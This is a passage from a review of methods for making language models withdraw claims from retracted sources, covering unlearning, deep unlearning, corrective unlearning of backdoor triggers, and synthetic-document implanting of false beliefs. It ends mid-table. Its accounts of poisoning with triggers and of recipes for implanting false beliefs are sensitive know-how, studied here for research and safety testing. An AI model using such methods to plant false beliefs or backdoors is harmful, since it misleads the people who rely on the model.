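In the main experiment, the feed-forward network in each layer has 500 neurons that are always active and a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons. Each source activates 100 of the sinks. A random number generator seeded with the source's name chooses them, so the same source always gets the same sinks. On average, two sources share only 100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 sinks per layer.

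Training separates the facts between the sinks and the shared neurons without anyone specifying where each belongs. When a fact appears in only one article, both the shared neurons and that article's sinks begin to learn it. But the shared neurons also receive updates from every other article, which interfere with the new fact. The sinks receive far fewer of these updates, so they learn the fact first, leaving little error to train the shared neurons. Facts that appear in many articles accumulate in the shared neurons instead.

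Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on Wikipedia, treating about 6 million articles as separate sources. To unlearn an article, they switched off its sinks and used those of the most similar article. They then compared the result with a model trained without the article:

| Type of fact | Closest case in the drug example | Retrained model | Sinks switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
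| In one article, and not predictable from the others | claim a | loses it | loses it |
| In one article, but predictable from the others | a finding that other evidence implies | keeps it | keeps it |
| In several articles | claim b | keeps it | keeps it |

Withdrawal requires this pattern. Switching the sinks back on restores the source, much as a problem solver can switch the assumption "R is sound" back on. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation, two common methods that change the weights after training, reduced knowledge of shared facts about as fast as knowledge of facts unique to the article.

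However, a fact counts as shared if several articles state it, even if they all took it from R. The shared neurons would probably learn it, and it would survive the removal of R. Developers could treat R and its copies as a single source, but NULLs requires them to define the sources before training. Ghosal and colleagues say that handling removal requests that don't match those sources is an open problem. They also haven't tested the method on larger models or checked whether the separation survives later stages of training.

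*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into experts, which are removable parts of a model. Developers can keep the full model for authorised users and release a version without those experts, after light use of ordinary unlearning to remove any hazardous knowledge that remains. But the method divides knowledge by topic, so removing an expert on the drug would remove the registry's evidence along with the trial's.

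### Changing the weights afterwards

Most existing models have neither shards nor sinks, so developers have to approximate retraining by adjusting the weights. One method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by lowering the log probability of each answer in the forget set. It has no natural stopping point, and too much of it makes the model break down altogether.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows down as the answer becomes less likely. If r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning, NPO minimises

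(2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive constant. Its gradient is the one used in gradient ascent, multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). This factor is 1 at the start, when r = 1. With β = 1, it falls to 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as likely as before.

Neither formula includes the remaining evidence, so both methods, like Fact Erasure, can lower the probability of claim a more than the retraction justifies.

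Another problem is that the result of unlearning depends on the order in which the model learned things. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies "local" methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set. It defines a model as having reached retrain equivalence if the average squared difference between its predictions and a retrained model's is at most some small number ε.

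Unlearning by gradient ascent can fail even in a model with a single weight. Suppose the weight is also the model's prediction, and the answer to forget is 1. Suppose too that two such models learn the same data in different orders and end at 0.9 and 1.1. Gradient ascent on the squared error, with a step size of 0.05, increases each model's distance from 1 by 10% per step. After 20 steps, the models are at 0.33 and 1.67, so they can't both be close to the prediction of the same retrained model.

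Yu and colleagues proved a more general result for linear regression, under these assumptions:

- The model has more weights than it needs to fit the data.
- It trains in two stages, each fitting a different dataset with a penalty for moving away from the previous weights.
- The inputs come from continuous probability distributions, and no input in the forget set is a linear combination of the others.
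- The test set is at least as large as the forget set.
- Unlearning is gradient ascent on the squared error, and is the same whatever the order of the stages.

The average squared difference between the two models' predictions then eventually grows exponentially with the number of unlearning steps. Past some point, at least one of the two models must be further than ε from the retrained model. One training order might still give a good match, but the method can't guarantee a match for both.

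Language models aren't linear, so Yu and colleagues also tested five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They finetuned each model on four datasets, one of which taught it to refuse unsafe requests, and varied that dataset's place in the order. They then used the same procedure to unlearn the refusals. With gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, the average log probability of refusing fell by 14.9 when the refusals had come first and by 2.9 when they had come last. In all but one combination of model and method, unlearning was slowest when it came straight after the refusal training. For two of the larger models, the order changed the effect on mathematical accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points.

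The training order also affected whether unlearning one wording of an answer removed another wording with the same meaning. In a smaller test on Llama 3.2 3B, the second wording was removed in two of six training orders. Retracting a source by unlearning might therefore stop a model from stating that "the drug lowers blood pressure" but not that "the drug reduces hypertension".

These results don't cover methods that use the retain set, that change the original training (as SISA and NULLs do), or that offer formal guarantees based on greater access to the model or data.

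Apparent forgetting may also be temporary. In one experiment in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs. Accuracy on the forgotten text fell from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate, and brief finetuning on that text brought it back to about 77%. Any model can learn from text it sees again, so the fairer test is whether the unlearned model relearns faster than a model that never saw the text. Ghosal and colleagues made this comparison after unlearning the Harry Potter books. With the sinks off, NULLs relearned at about the same rate as a retrained model, while 10 steps of finetuning reversed the unlearning done by NPO. Someone who later finetunes an unlearned model on similar papers might therefore bring back a retracted claim by accident.

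### Deep unlearning

A model that can no longer output a fact may still be able to derive it from others. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fictional woman, Camila Flores, whose child is Wyatt Ross. If the model unlearns this but retains the facts that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Camila's husband, it can derive that Wyatt is her child, using a rule that treats a husband's children as his wife's.

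Let K be the facts that the model knew, U the facts that it lost, and Ω(K \ U, 𝓡) everything that follows from the remaining facts under a set of rules 𝓡. The model has deeply unlearned a fact k if

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, 𝓡)

There may be several ways to do this. If the two facts above are the only route to the conclusion, the model can lose the target along with either the fact about Wyatt's father or the fact about Camila's husband. Each pair is a minimal deep unlearning set, because restoring either fact in it would make the target available again.

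Wu and colleagues measure recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the model has lost, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model has kept. Suppose the model knew 12 facts and lost the target, both supporting facts and one unrelated fact. It has lost both members of a minimal set, so recall is 1. It has kept eight of the ten facts outside the set, so accuracy is 0.8. If it had lost only the target, recall would be 0.5 and accuracy 1.

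To test unlearning methods, they invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules about families. They finetuned four models on these facts and tried to unlearn 55 relationships, one at a time. Gradient ascent could remove the target itself without much loss of accuracy. Removing enough supporting facts to reach a recall of 0.8 was much more damaging:

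| Model | Accuracy with gradient ascent | Accuracy with NPO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Two other methods scored at most 0.64. Even in the best result, therefore, unlearning a single relationship meant losing 23% of the other facts. The losses were greatest among facts similar to the one being unlearned. After gradient ascent, the two Llama models kept over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships.

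The threshold of 0.8 is also lenient. A fact stops being deducible only when the model has lost every member of some minimal set, which means a recall of 1. At 0.8, the model may still have everything it needs to deduce the target.

### Working forwards and backwards

Deep unlearning resembles withdrawal but traces the connections in the opposite direction, from a conclusion back to the premises that could be used to rebuild it. Withdrawal works forwards from a source or premise to the conclusions that rest on it. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, draw the same contrast between deep unlearning and multi-hop knowledge editing, which also works forwards.

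After R's retraction, a model should drop a and c and keep b. Deep unlearning can give a different result whichever claim someone chooses as the target:

| Target | What deep unlearning requires | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| a: lowers blood pressure | remove a and break every other route to it | c may stay, if the model stored it separately |
| b: safe at 10 mg | remove b and break every route to it, including the one from the registry | b should have stayed |
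| c: doctors should prescribe | remove c, and either a or b | the model may lose b and keep a |

In the last case, the model could lose a well-supported safety claim and keep the discredited one, and still satisfy the definition in full.

Working backwards can still help with a withdrawal. Suppose the model learned from R that the drug relaxes blood vessels (claim v), and it can infer a from v. If a developer removes only a, the model could infer it again from v. But if an independent study also supports v, the model should still be able to infer a. The developer needs to know where v came from to tell these cases apart.

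Shumailov and colleagues treat such inferences as a weakness of unlearning. In their example, a model unlearns the concept of a tiger but keeps "cat", "big" and "striped", which it needs for other purposes, so a user can easily define a tiger for it again. This is a serious flaw when the aim is to keep a model from giving instructions for making a bomb. But a conclusion drawn from a withdrawn source should survive if it still follows from well-supported premises.

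Wang and colleagues' method, DUMIC, looks for a set of facts whose removal would break every chain of facts leading back to a target. It prompts the model for related facts and examines the model's internal vectors for names that its answers leave out. Another language model then checks which chains really support the target. Of the sets that would break all of these chains, DUMIC chooses the one with the lowest total confidence.

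For example, a model could infer that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings from their shared father or their shared mother. Suppose its confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.6 that he is Ginny's, 0.8 that Molly is Ron's mother, and 0.7 that she is Ginny's. Removing both facts about Ginny's parents blocks both inferences and removes a total confidence of 1.3, compared with 3.0 for removing all four facts.

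Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 Harry Potter facts per model. The table gives their results with gradient ascent. For each model, the first score measures how much unlearning weakened the supporting chains, and the second is the share of answers about nearby facts that stayed the same.

| Facts unlearned | Qwen3.5 27B: chains weakened | Qwen3.5 27B: nearby answers kept | Gemma 4 31B: chains weakened | Gemma 4 31B: nearby answers kept |
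|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.552 | 0.888 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.963 | 0.707 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Targets and the cheapest cut | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.690 | 0.905 |

The cut prevented the collapse in Gemma but also left many more chains intact. In Qwen, its advantage over removing every supporting fact was small. DUMIC also became less effective with more targets. On Qwen, the score for weakened chains, averaged across five unlearning methods, fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200.

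DUMIC chooses what to remove based on the model's confidence and not on the source, which makes its selection method unsuitable for a retraction. If R was a famous trial, the model's confidence in a might be higher than its confidence in b. DUMIC would then remove b to stop the model from inferring c.

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that includes some questions whose answers follow from the unlearned fact. If a model has unlearned that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, one question might be "On which continent did Louis Joseph hold citizenship?" The benchmark has six types of multi-hop question, each with a different logical structure. It measures "forget quality" as the percentage by which the model's accuracy falls after unlearning.

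The scores varied widely between question types. With gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, forget quality was 72.0 on direct questions and 82.8 on simple chains like the one above, but only 33.3 on questions that require eliminating alternatives. A method that shifts the model's attention away from key words scored −54.8 on questions that apply a general rule to a particular case, meaning the model answered more of them correctly than before. Qian and colleagues also found that storing the weights less precisely often restored forgotten answers. For gradient ascent on the same model, it restored 85.7% of those to direct questions and 88.5% of those to multi-hop questions.

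These tests measure whether removing a fact also removes the conclusions drawn from it, which most editing benchmarks don't. But they count every correct answer as a leak, even if the model has other evidence for it. A model may retain evidence that Louis Joseph was European without retaining the fact that he was French. Forget quality also gives a confident wrong answer the same credit as "I don't know", so a model could score 100 by answering that he was Brazilian.

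### When only some of the bad data is known

Developers who learn that a source is bad often won't know about all the documents that repeat its claims. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) introduced a version of unlearning for cases where someone has mislabelled or tampered with part of the training data and the developers have found only some of it. The fraction they have found is called the discovery rate. Retraining on the remaining data, known as the retain set, is no longer the ideal, because it still contains the bad data they haven't found.

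Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, tested this on image classifiers, with 1,000 corrupted training images and discovery rates from 10% to 100%. They used three kinds of corruption: random wrong labels, labels swapped between two classes, and a small visual trigger that made the model assign any image to one class. These are average results for one type of network on the CIFAR-10 image collection:

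| Method | Corrupted images now classified correctly | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Retraining without the identified images | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0% | 87.0% |
| NPO | 64.8% | 87.6% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

Retraining corrected fewer images than gradient ascent or NPO because it learned the undiscovered corrupted images again, while the other two methods use only the identified ones. It did especially badly when the corruption followed a consistent pattern. A random wrong label affects little beyond its own image, but a few remaining images with the trigger are enough to teach the model the pattern. A retracted finding that many documents repeat is probably more like the trigger, since a few overlooked copies could teach it to the model again.

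REM, the researchers' own method, adds new neurons to the network and uses NPO to remove the known corruption from the original ones. It then trains on all the data again, including the bad images nobody has identified, and sends every identified bad image along the same path through the new neurons. The corruption collects there, including much of what nobody had identified, and REM then deletes the new neurons. With half of the trigger images identified, the share of trigger images that the original neurons assigned to the attacker's class fell from 99% to about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes.

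Of the unlearning experiments, this one most closely matches the case of a discredited source, but it leaves out two important parts of the problem. Each corrupted image has a known correct label to restore, whereas after a retraction nobody may know the correct answer. An image classifier also doesn't use one label as a premise for another, so there are no derived conclusions to check.

Finding all the bad data doesn't guarantee success either. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning methods on image classifiers whose owners had identified every poisoned image. Several methods restored or preserved accuracy on ordinary images but didn't stop the attack. With two of them, the attack still succeeded almost every time.

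*Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for developers who no longer have the training data. They briefly finetune the model on a small set of new examples with the same kind of corruption, which makes the problem worse. They then measure how the weights changed and subtract a multiple of that change from the original weights. To adapt this to R, a developer could write documents that repeat the trial's claims. But the subtraction would then target the claims themselves, so it could weaken b as well as a, even though the registry still supports b.

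## Telling a model that something it learned came from a bad source

Unlearning requires access to a model's weights and often damages claims that should stay. It would be much simpler to tell the model that a journal has retracted trial report R and let it revise its conclusions. A doctor could try to remember which of her conclusions came from R. But nothing in a language model's weights labels claim a (the drug lowers blood pressure) as coming from R, so the model may have no way to work out which claims to drop.

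To test how a model responds when told that a claim came from a bad source, researchers need to know where the model learned the claim. Ordinary training text is unsuitable because a claim may appear in thousands of documents that nobody has listed. Researchers can instead write documents containing a new claim, train the model on them, and then tell it that those documents were a bad source.

### Implanting a claim with generated documents

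Synthetic document finetuning trains a model on many generated documents that all presuppose a chosen claim. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time:

1. They wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including background and likely consequences.
2. A language model listed kinds of documents that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks. It then thought of specific documents of each kind, wrote them and revised them.
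3. They mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama to predict the text.

Generating the documents cost about $80 per claim. The web pages and a marker at the start of each generated document kept the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations.

The claims differed in how much they conflicted with what the model already knew:

| Kind of claim | Number | Example |
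|---|---|---|
| Contradicts basic knowledge | 9 | gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Plausible but technically false | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| False version of an event from before the model's training ended | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 |
| False version of a later event | 5 | Syria's government crushed the uprising of December 2024 |

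Slocum and colleagues then tested whether the model used each claim or only repeated it. One false claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. As a downstream task, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven. To test a causal implication, they asked about safety rules in commercial bakeries without mentioning the claim. They also asked for a rough numerical estimate, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly its ovens wear out. They used another language model to classify each answer as fitting the false claim or the truth.

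The researchers compared document training with two other methods. The first was a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. They had a language model write 20 prompts for each claim and used the most convincing one. The second was AlphaEdit, for which they split each description into single-sentence edits.

Models used the implanted claims in all three tests, whether they were trained on documents or received the claims in a prompt, but they did worse on downstream tasks when a claim contradicted basic knowledge. AlphaEdit mostly failed, even with many more edits per claim. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which was designed for short facts with a clear subject and object.

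One implanted claim was that financial traders unconsciously favour prices that match Fibonacci ratios. When asked how to redesign a finance degree, the model trained on documents recommended courses in psychology and neuroscience, citing the invented research. Like claim c (doctors should prescribe the drug), this recommendation is a conclusion that rests on a bad source.

The document method seems to avoid much of the ripple problem that affects weight editing. But the descriptions included consequences of each claim, so some documents may have stated conclusions that the model was supposed to infer in the tests. Separately, the researchers kept the number of documents fixed and varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. More variety hardly affected performance on direct questions but greatly improved it on indirect tests. Varied documents may teach a model to reason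 from a claim, or they may just cover more of its consequences. If they just cover more consequences, the model would have stored those conclusions separately, and withdrawing the claim would not necessarily remove them.

### Warning the model about its training

In the condition closest to a retraction, the system prompt began "You were just finetuned on something false." It told the model to answer according to what it actually believed, using common sense and first principles. This only slightly lowered belief in claims implanted through documents, but belief fell much more when the claim had come from a prompt.

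In the Kansas example, voters had rejected the amendment. After the warning, the model that had learned the false claim from documents still answered that the amendment had passed, 52% to 48%. The model that had only received the claim in a prompt correctly answered that voters had rejected it.

Slocum and colleagues also tried other ways of putting pressure on the claims implanted through documents:

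| What the model received | Effect on belief |
|---|---|
| An instruction to scrutinise its knowledge | minimal |
| A warning that its training had included something false | slight fall |
| More time to reason (tested with Qwen3 32B) | negligible |
| Four rounds of counter-arguments from another model | little change for most claims |
| A request to find the error in a text that states the claim | large fall for claims that contradict basic knowledge, much less for others |
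| Search results that describe the true facts | large fall |

Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were the least stable. For example, one model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model had learned plenty of other things that conflicted with this law, but very little that could indicate the result of a vote in Kansas.

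A reasoner following the coherence theory would behave roughly this way, giving up whatever fits badly with its other beliefs. Under the foundations theory, a model that learned the claims came from invented documents should drop the Kansas claim as readily as the one about gravity, because both rest entirely on those documents.

The search results worked better than the warning, but they are rebutting evidence, whereas the warning is closer to undercutting evidence. Their success also doesn't show that the trained models weighed evidence well, because both they and the original, untrained model seem to have deferred to whatever the search returned. When the researchers gave the original model search results that supported the false claims, it accepted most kinds of claim about as readily as the trained models accepted the truth.

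### Why the warning is an imperfect test

The warning named neither a claim nor a source, so to act on it, the model would first have to identify which of its beliefs came from the recent training. A retraction notice names the paper, which would at least narrow the search to beliefs about that paper's subject.

Slocum and colleagues told models that they had recently learned something false and asked what it was. When the training data included the marker and the web pages, models could almost never identify the implanted claim from a single question. Models trained on the generated documents alone sometimes could, but they mentioned the claim about as often when told that the new information was true. They probably mentioned it because it was prominent in their training, not because they had recognised it as false.

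The weights may still hold some trace of where a claim came from. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal vectors. The classifier could tell most of the false implanted claims from true statements, but not the five about later events or three of the five about earlier ones. It caught more of the claims about earlier events when the researchers left the implanted true claims out of its training, which let it also use signs of synthetic text. Generated documents therefore leave a detectable mark, but the models' answers suggest that the models can't easily use it.

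The scoring is also poorly suited to measuring withdrawal. The judge sorted answers by whether they fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers discarded ambiguous ones. If a model responded to the warning with "I'm no longer sure", its score might therefore not have changed. This matters less for the Kansas vote than it would for a drug that nobody else had tested, because the model had learned the true result in its original training and could return to it.

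Finally, the researchers tested the warning's effect with direct questions about each claim and did not repeat the tests of the claims' consequences. The experiment therefore can't show whether a warned model would stop recommending psychology courses, even when it gave up the claim about traders.

Despite these limits, the results suggest that a general warning is not enough. Belief in the implanted claims stayed level or rose with model size, so larger models are not obviously better at resisting them, and the method worked especially well on GPT-4.1. However, the best models are now well ahead of all those tested and may be better at questioning what they have learned.

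### Warnings at the time of learning

Slocum and colleagues put warnings in the training data. They added a notice to the top of every generated document saying that someone had inserted the document to make language models believe something false. In another version, the notice also identified the false statements. Both versions reduced belief in claims that contradict basic knowledge but had little or no effect on belief in other claims. When shown the documents and asked whether to trust them, the models easily identified them as untrustworthy, but they apparently didn't use this ability during training.

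The source's apparent credibility also made little difference to belief, which was about the same whether the documents cited well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic.

An instruction to pretend did prevent learning. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which a system prompt labeled the facts false and told the model to act as if they were true. Without that prompt, the trained model did not treat the facts as true. The researchers suggest that the training had changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

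Models can learn to trust some sources more than others. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using two invented sources, each represented by a tag made of random letters. They trained Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion weights, in two stages.

In the first stage, the model read definitions that each gave a famous person a meaningless alias and carried one of two tags. A definition might consist of a tag, the alias "xyz" and the name "Cleopatra". The model also read questions and answers that used only the aliases, such as "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen". Definitions with the first tag always agreed with these answers, so using them helped the model predict the text. Definitions with the second tag never agreed with the answers, so if one of them called Socrates "abc", the answers about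 "abc" were wrong for Socrates.

The second stage introduced new people and aliases but contained only definitions, all of them accurate. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered more questions correctly if the definition had come with the first tag. The researchers chose new random tags each time they repeated the experiment, so the difference must have come from the first stage. The model had learned which source to learn from, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues call implicit meta-learning.

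The effect was small but statistically significant, and it grew when the tags indicated accuracy more reliably. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion weights. It remains puzzling that, when asked directly for the person behind an alias, the model did better with a third tag absent from its training data than with the reliable one.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the failure of the notices. In the first stage, the model saw many examples in which relying on a tag helped or hurt its predictions. In the other experiment, the notices only stated that the documents were false, and nothing else in the training rewarded the model for disregarding those documents.

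Implicit meta-learning concerns how much a model trusts a source when learning from it, not whether the model later withdraws what it learned. The main experiment doesn't discredit a tag after the model has learned from it. If the first tag later proved unreliable, the model might learn less from new definitions that carried it, but there is no reason to expect it to forget the old ones. Similarly, a model that learned to distrust a journal might learn less from its next issue and still repeat what it had learned from R.

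### What models know about retracted papers

Retracted scientific papers are a real example. A model's training text may include the paper, news reports about it, later papers that cite it, and the retraction notice. The trained model can go wrong in at least two ways. It may not have learned about the retraction, or it may have learned about it but fail to use that information when answering a question about the subject.

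Thelwall (2026) tested the first possibility in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* He took 161 retracted articles that had attracted a lot of attention on social media. Journals had retracted them all before October 2023, early enough for the models to have learned of the retractions in training. He gave three models each article's title and abstract and asked whether the article had been retracted. The models ran offline, so they couldn't look up the answer.

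GPT OSS 120B identified 29 of the retracted articles (18%), Gemma 3 27B identified 25 (16%), and DeepSeek R1 70B identified 19 (12%). These were famous cases, so the models would probably do worse on an ordinary retracted trial.

Luck alone does not explain the correct answers. When Thelwall asked about articles that journals had not retracted, the models wrongly called them retracted only 28 times in about 48,800 answers. All three models identified the same 14 retracted articles, compared with about 0.5 expected if their answers had been independent. But their explanations were often wrong. For example, Gemma correctly called a paper on superconductivity retracted but attributed this to fabricated data. The journal's notice described problems with the origin of the materials, the measurements and the data processing.

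Some of the failures may have occurred even though the model had information about the retraction. When a model answered that an article had not been retracted, it often gave as its reason that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction, so it may have checked only the text it was given. Thelwall suggests that models might also store information about a retraction in a form that they can't connect with the article's title and abstract. Similarly, edited models can sometimes state a new fact but not use it in a longer chain of reasoning.

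Models can't make up for this by judging the papers themselves. When Thelwall asked the same three models whether published articles contained clear methodological errors, they answered yes for most articles in every journal he tested, and Gemma did so for at least 97%.

The second kind of failure appears when someone asks about a paper's subject rather than whether it has been retracted. Thelwall and four co-authors studied this in *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?* (2025). According to Thelwall, the results suggested that models without web access might never take a retraction into account when answering a relevant question. *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (McIntosh and Agrawal, 2026) gives two recent examples. When asked for trustworthy research on how soy labels affect taste, ChatGPT recommended a paper that the journal had retracted in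 2017, without mentioning the retraction. For a question about the immune system, it recommended a 2015 paper as the best one to cite, although the journal had retracted it in 2024 for falsified data.

Two examples can't show how often this happens. They also can't show why, because a model that doesn't know about a retraction and one that ignores it would give the same recommendation. A researcher would have to ask both questions about the same article:

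| | The model doesn't know | The model knows but doesn't act |
|---|---|---|
| "Has this article been retracted?" | says no, or is unsure | says yes |
| "What does the research show?" | relies on the article | relies on the article |
| Likely remedy | supply the article's status | make the model check the status before answering |

Thelwall's 2026 study addressed only the first question. Its results suggest that offline models could have given most of their bad answers because they hadn't learned of the retraction or couldn't recall it. They don't show whether a model would disregard the findings of the few articles it correctly identified as retracted.

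Giving models web access could help with the first problem, but only if the search results show whether an article has been retracted. Chauhan (2026) points out in *Dead Science Walking* that a system can't give less weight to retracted evidence if nothing in its context identifies it as retracted. The model would also have to act on that information once it found it.

### Keeping the claim in the prompt

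If a warning can't reliably remove a belief from a model's weights, it might be better to keep doubtful claims only in the prompt, where someone can delete them. But a model often treats a false claim in an ordinary prompt as something it has been told and gives it up under pressure.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to treat any claim in a special part of its prompt as its own knowledge. They wanted safety tests of AI systems to need less training, since testing a model under different false beliefs normally requires separate training for each one. They generated documents about 1,025 facts, around 500 for most facts, and placed the relevant fact between a pair of "facts" tags before each document. They then trained Qwen3 8B to predict the document but not the tagged fact. Afterwards, they could put a new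 fact between the tags and use the model as an ordinary chatbot.

A model counted as believing a fact if it answered as though the fact were true and didn't mention the prompt as its source. The original model did this 9% of the time on simple questions about facts that had not appeared in training. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

The trained models also used the facts in further reasoning. When the tagged fact was that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, one model calculated that the company was 28 years old in 2023. On questions about consequences and on numerical estimates, the method performed almost as well as training a separate model on documents about each fact, except for facts about events after the model's original training.

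The beliefs were less stable under pressure than those from separate training, but much more stable than those from an ordinary prompt. After a user told the model twice that it was wrong, it still asserted the tagged fact in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

Deleting the tagged line might therefore withdraw a claim along with the conclusions drawn from it. In the Apple example, the model should go back to calculating the company's age from the correct date. There would be no need to search for dependent claims, because the model works out its conclusions from the prompt each time.

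Sutradhar and Roger tested part of this idea. In trial runs at the learning rate they chose, a model believed the false facts when the tag was present, but without the tag it believed them no more than the untrained model did. The beliefs persisted without the tag at higher learning rates. They also persisted when the training data consisted only of documents, at a rate of 0.56 in the best case. Sutradhar and Roger therefore added ordinary questions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact, and trained the model to answer them as the original model had.

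Training of this kind can also have effects that deleting a line wouldn't undo. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as the "Ondari River", were real. The average probability given to "real" was 0.8% in the original model, 11.6% after training with the tags, and 34.3% in models trained on documents about a single false fact.

The paper doesn't test what happens if someone deletes the tagged line from a conversation after the model has used it. An earlier answer that Apple was 28 years old would remain in the context, and the model could use it as a premise.

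The training could make this problem worse. When the original model used a tagged fact, it almost always said that the fact came from the prompt, which would later help a reader, or the model itself, find the answers that depended on it. Sutradhar and Roger trained the model not to do this, first with the documents and then, in another version, by also rewarding answers that used the fact without mentioning its source. That made sense for their purpose, but it removes the only record of where the claim came from.

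## Withdrawing a premise within a conversation

Suppose a user pastes R, a report of a drug trial, into a conversation and asks whether doctors should prescribe the drug. The model answers yes, because R reports that the drug lowers blood pressure. The user then says that the journal has retracted R. Withdrawing this premise should be easier than withdrawing a claim learned in training, because the premise, the conclusion and the retraction are all in the context, so the model doesn't have to work out where the claim came from.

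Researchers usually study such cases with short logic puzzles or invented facts, so that a model can't rely on what it learned in training.

### Removing a single premise

Belief-R, a benchmark introduced in *Belief Revision* (2024), adapts a task that psychologists use with people. The model receives a rule and a fact that together imply a conclusion, then a second rule. For example, the first rule might be that doctors prescribe a drug if it lowers blood pressure, and the fact might be that this drug does. If the second rule is that doctors prescribe a drug if it is safe, a sensible reader treats safety as a further requirement and no longer concludes that doctors prescribe this drug. If the second rule is that doctors prescribe a drug if it relieves migraines, it only gives an alternative reason to prescribe one, and the conclusion stands.

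Small models still have trouble with the first kind of item. In *ArgGYM*, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion weights, almost never gave up a conclusion on Belief-R when the new rule called for it. Training the model on formal puzzles about conflicting arguments raised its success on new puzzles of that type from 20.4% to 53.3% but made no difference on Belief-R.

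*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) used smaller changes with clearer effects. In each test, a model reads a list of premises and labels a statement true, false or uncertain. It then reads a revised list that differs by one premise and labels the statement again.

| Change to the premises | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Add a premise that supports the statement | accept the statement |
| Add a fact that defeats the statement | revise its answer |
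| Remove a premise that supported the statement | answer "uncertain" |
| Add an irrelevant fact | keep its answer |

Removing a supporting premise is a withdrawal, and DeltaLogic requires the same result as a truth maintenance system.

Dhanda tested four small models. In this table, the figures for wrongly keeping or changing an answer count only tests in which the first answer was correct:

| Model | Tests | Correct before the change | Correct after it | Wrongly kept the answer | Wrongly changed the answer | Answered "uncertain" |
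|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30 | 30% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30 | 67% | 47% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20 | 65% | 45% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 20 | 95% | 85% | 20% | 10% | 35% |

When Dhanda removed a supporting premise, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B answered wrongly every time, although Qwen3-1.7B was always right when a supporting premise was added. Qwen3-0.6B answered correctly after removals, but only because it answered "uncertain" to everything. Phi-4-mini got 67% of the removals right, but it also changed some answers that it should have kept.

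The samples are tiny, so Phi-4-mini's score on removals may be based on only a few tests. The models also had to choose a label without first reasoning in writing. And they had to notice that a premise was missing from the new list, which a retraction notice would make explicit.

### Recognising a weaker case but keeping the conclusion

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) generates longer conversations, in which several updates may arrive one after another. It builds them from graphs of rules and exceptions, so a program can compute the correct answer at every turn. The objects and properties have made-up names such as "Kitylu", which prevents models from relying on remembered facts. Some conversations use rules that normally hold but have exceptions. Others use categories whose members inherit properties unless something blocks the inheritance. Unlike the editing benchmarks, DERELAB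 also covers restoration, in which an update reinstates a conclusion that an earlier update defeated.

Sadhu and colleagues put 18,390 questions from 900 conversations to nine models, one of which they ran both with and without written reasoning. They looked at what happened when a model was answering "yes" and an update either supported or defeated that answer. The bias gap is the model's accuracy after supporting updates minus its accuracy after defeating ones. These are the gaps for some of the models:

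| Model | Reasoning model? | Gap for rules with exceptions | Gap for inherited properties |
|---|---|---|---|
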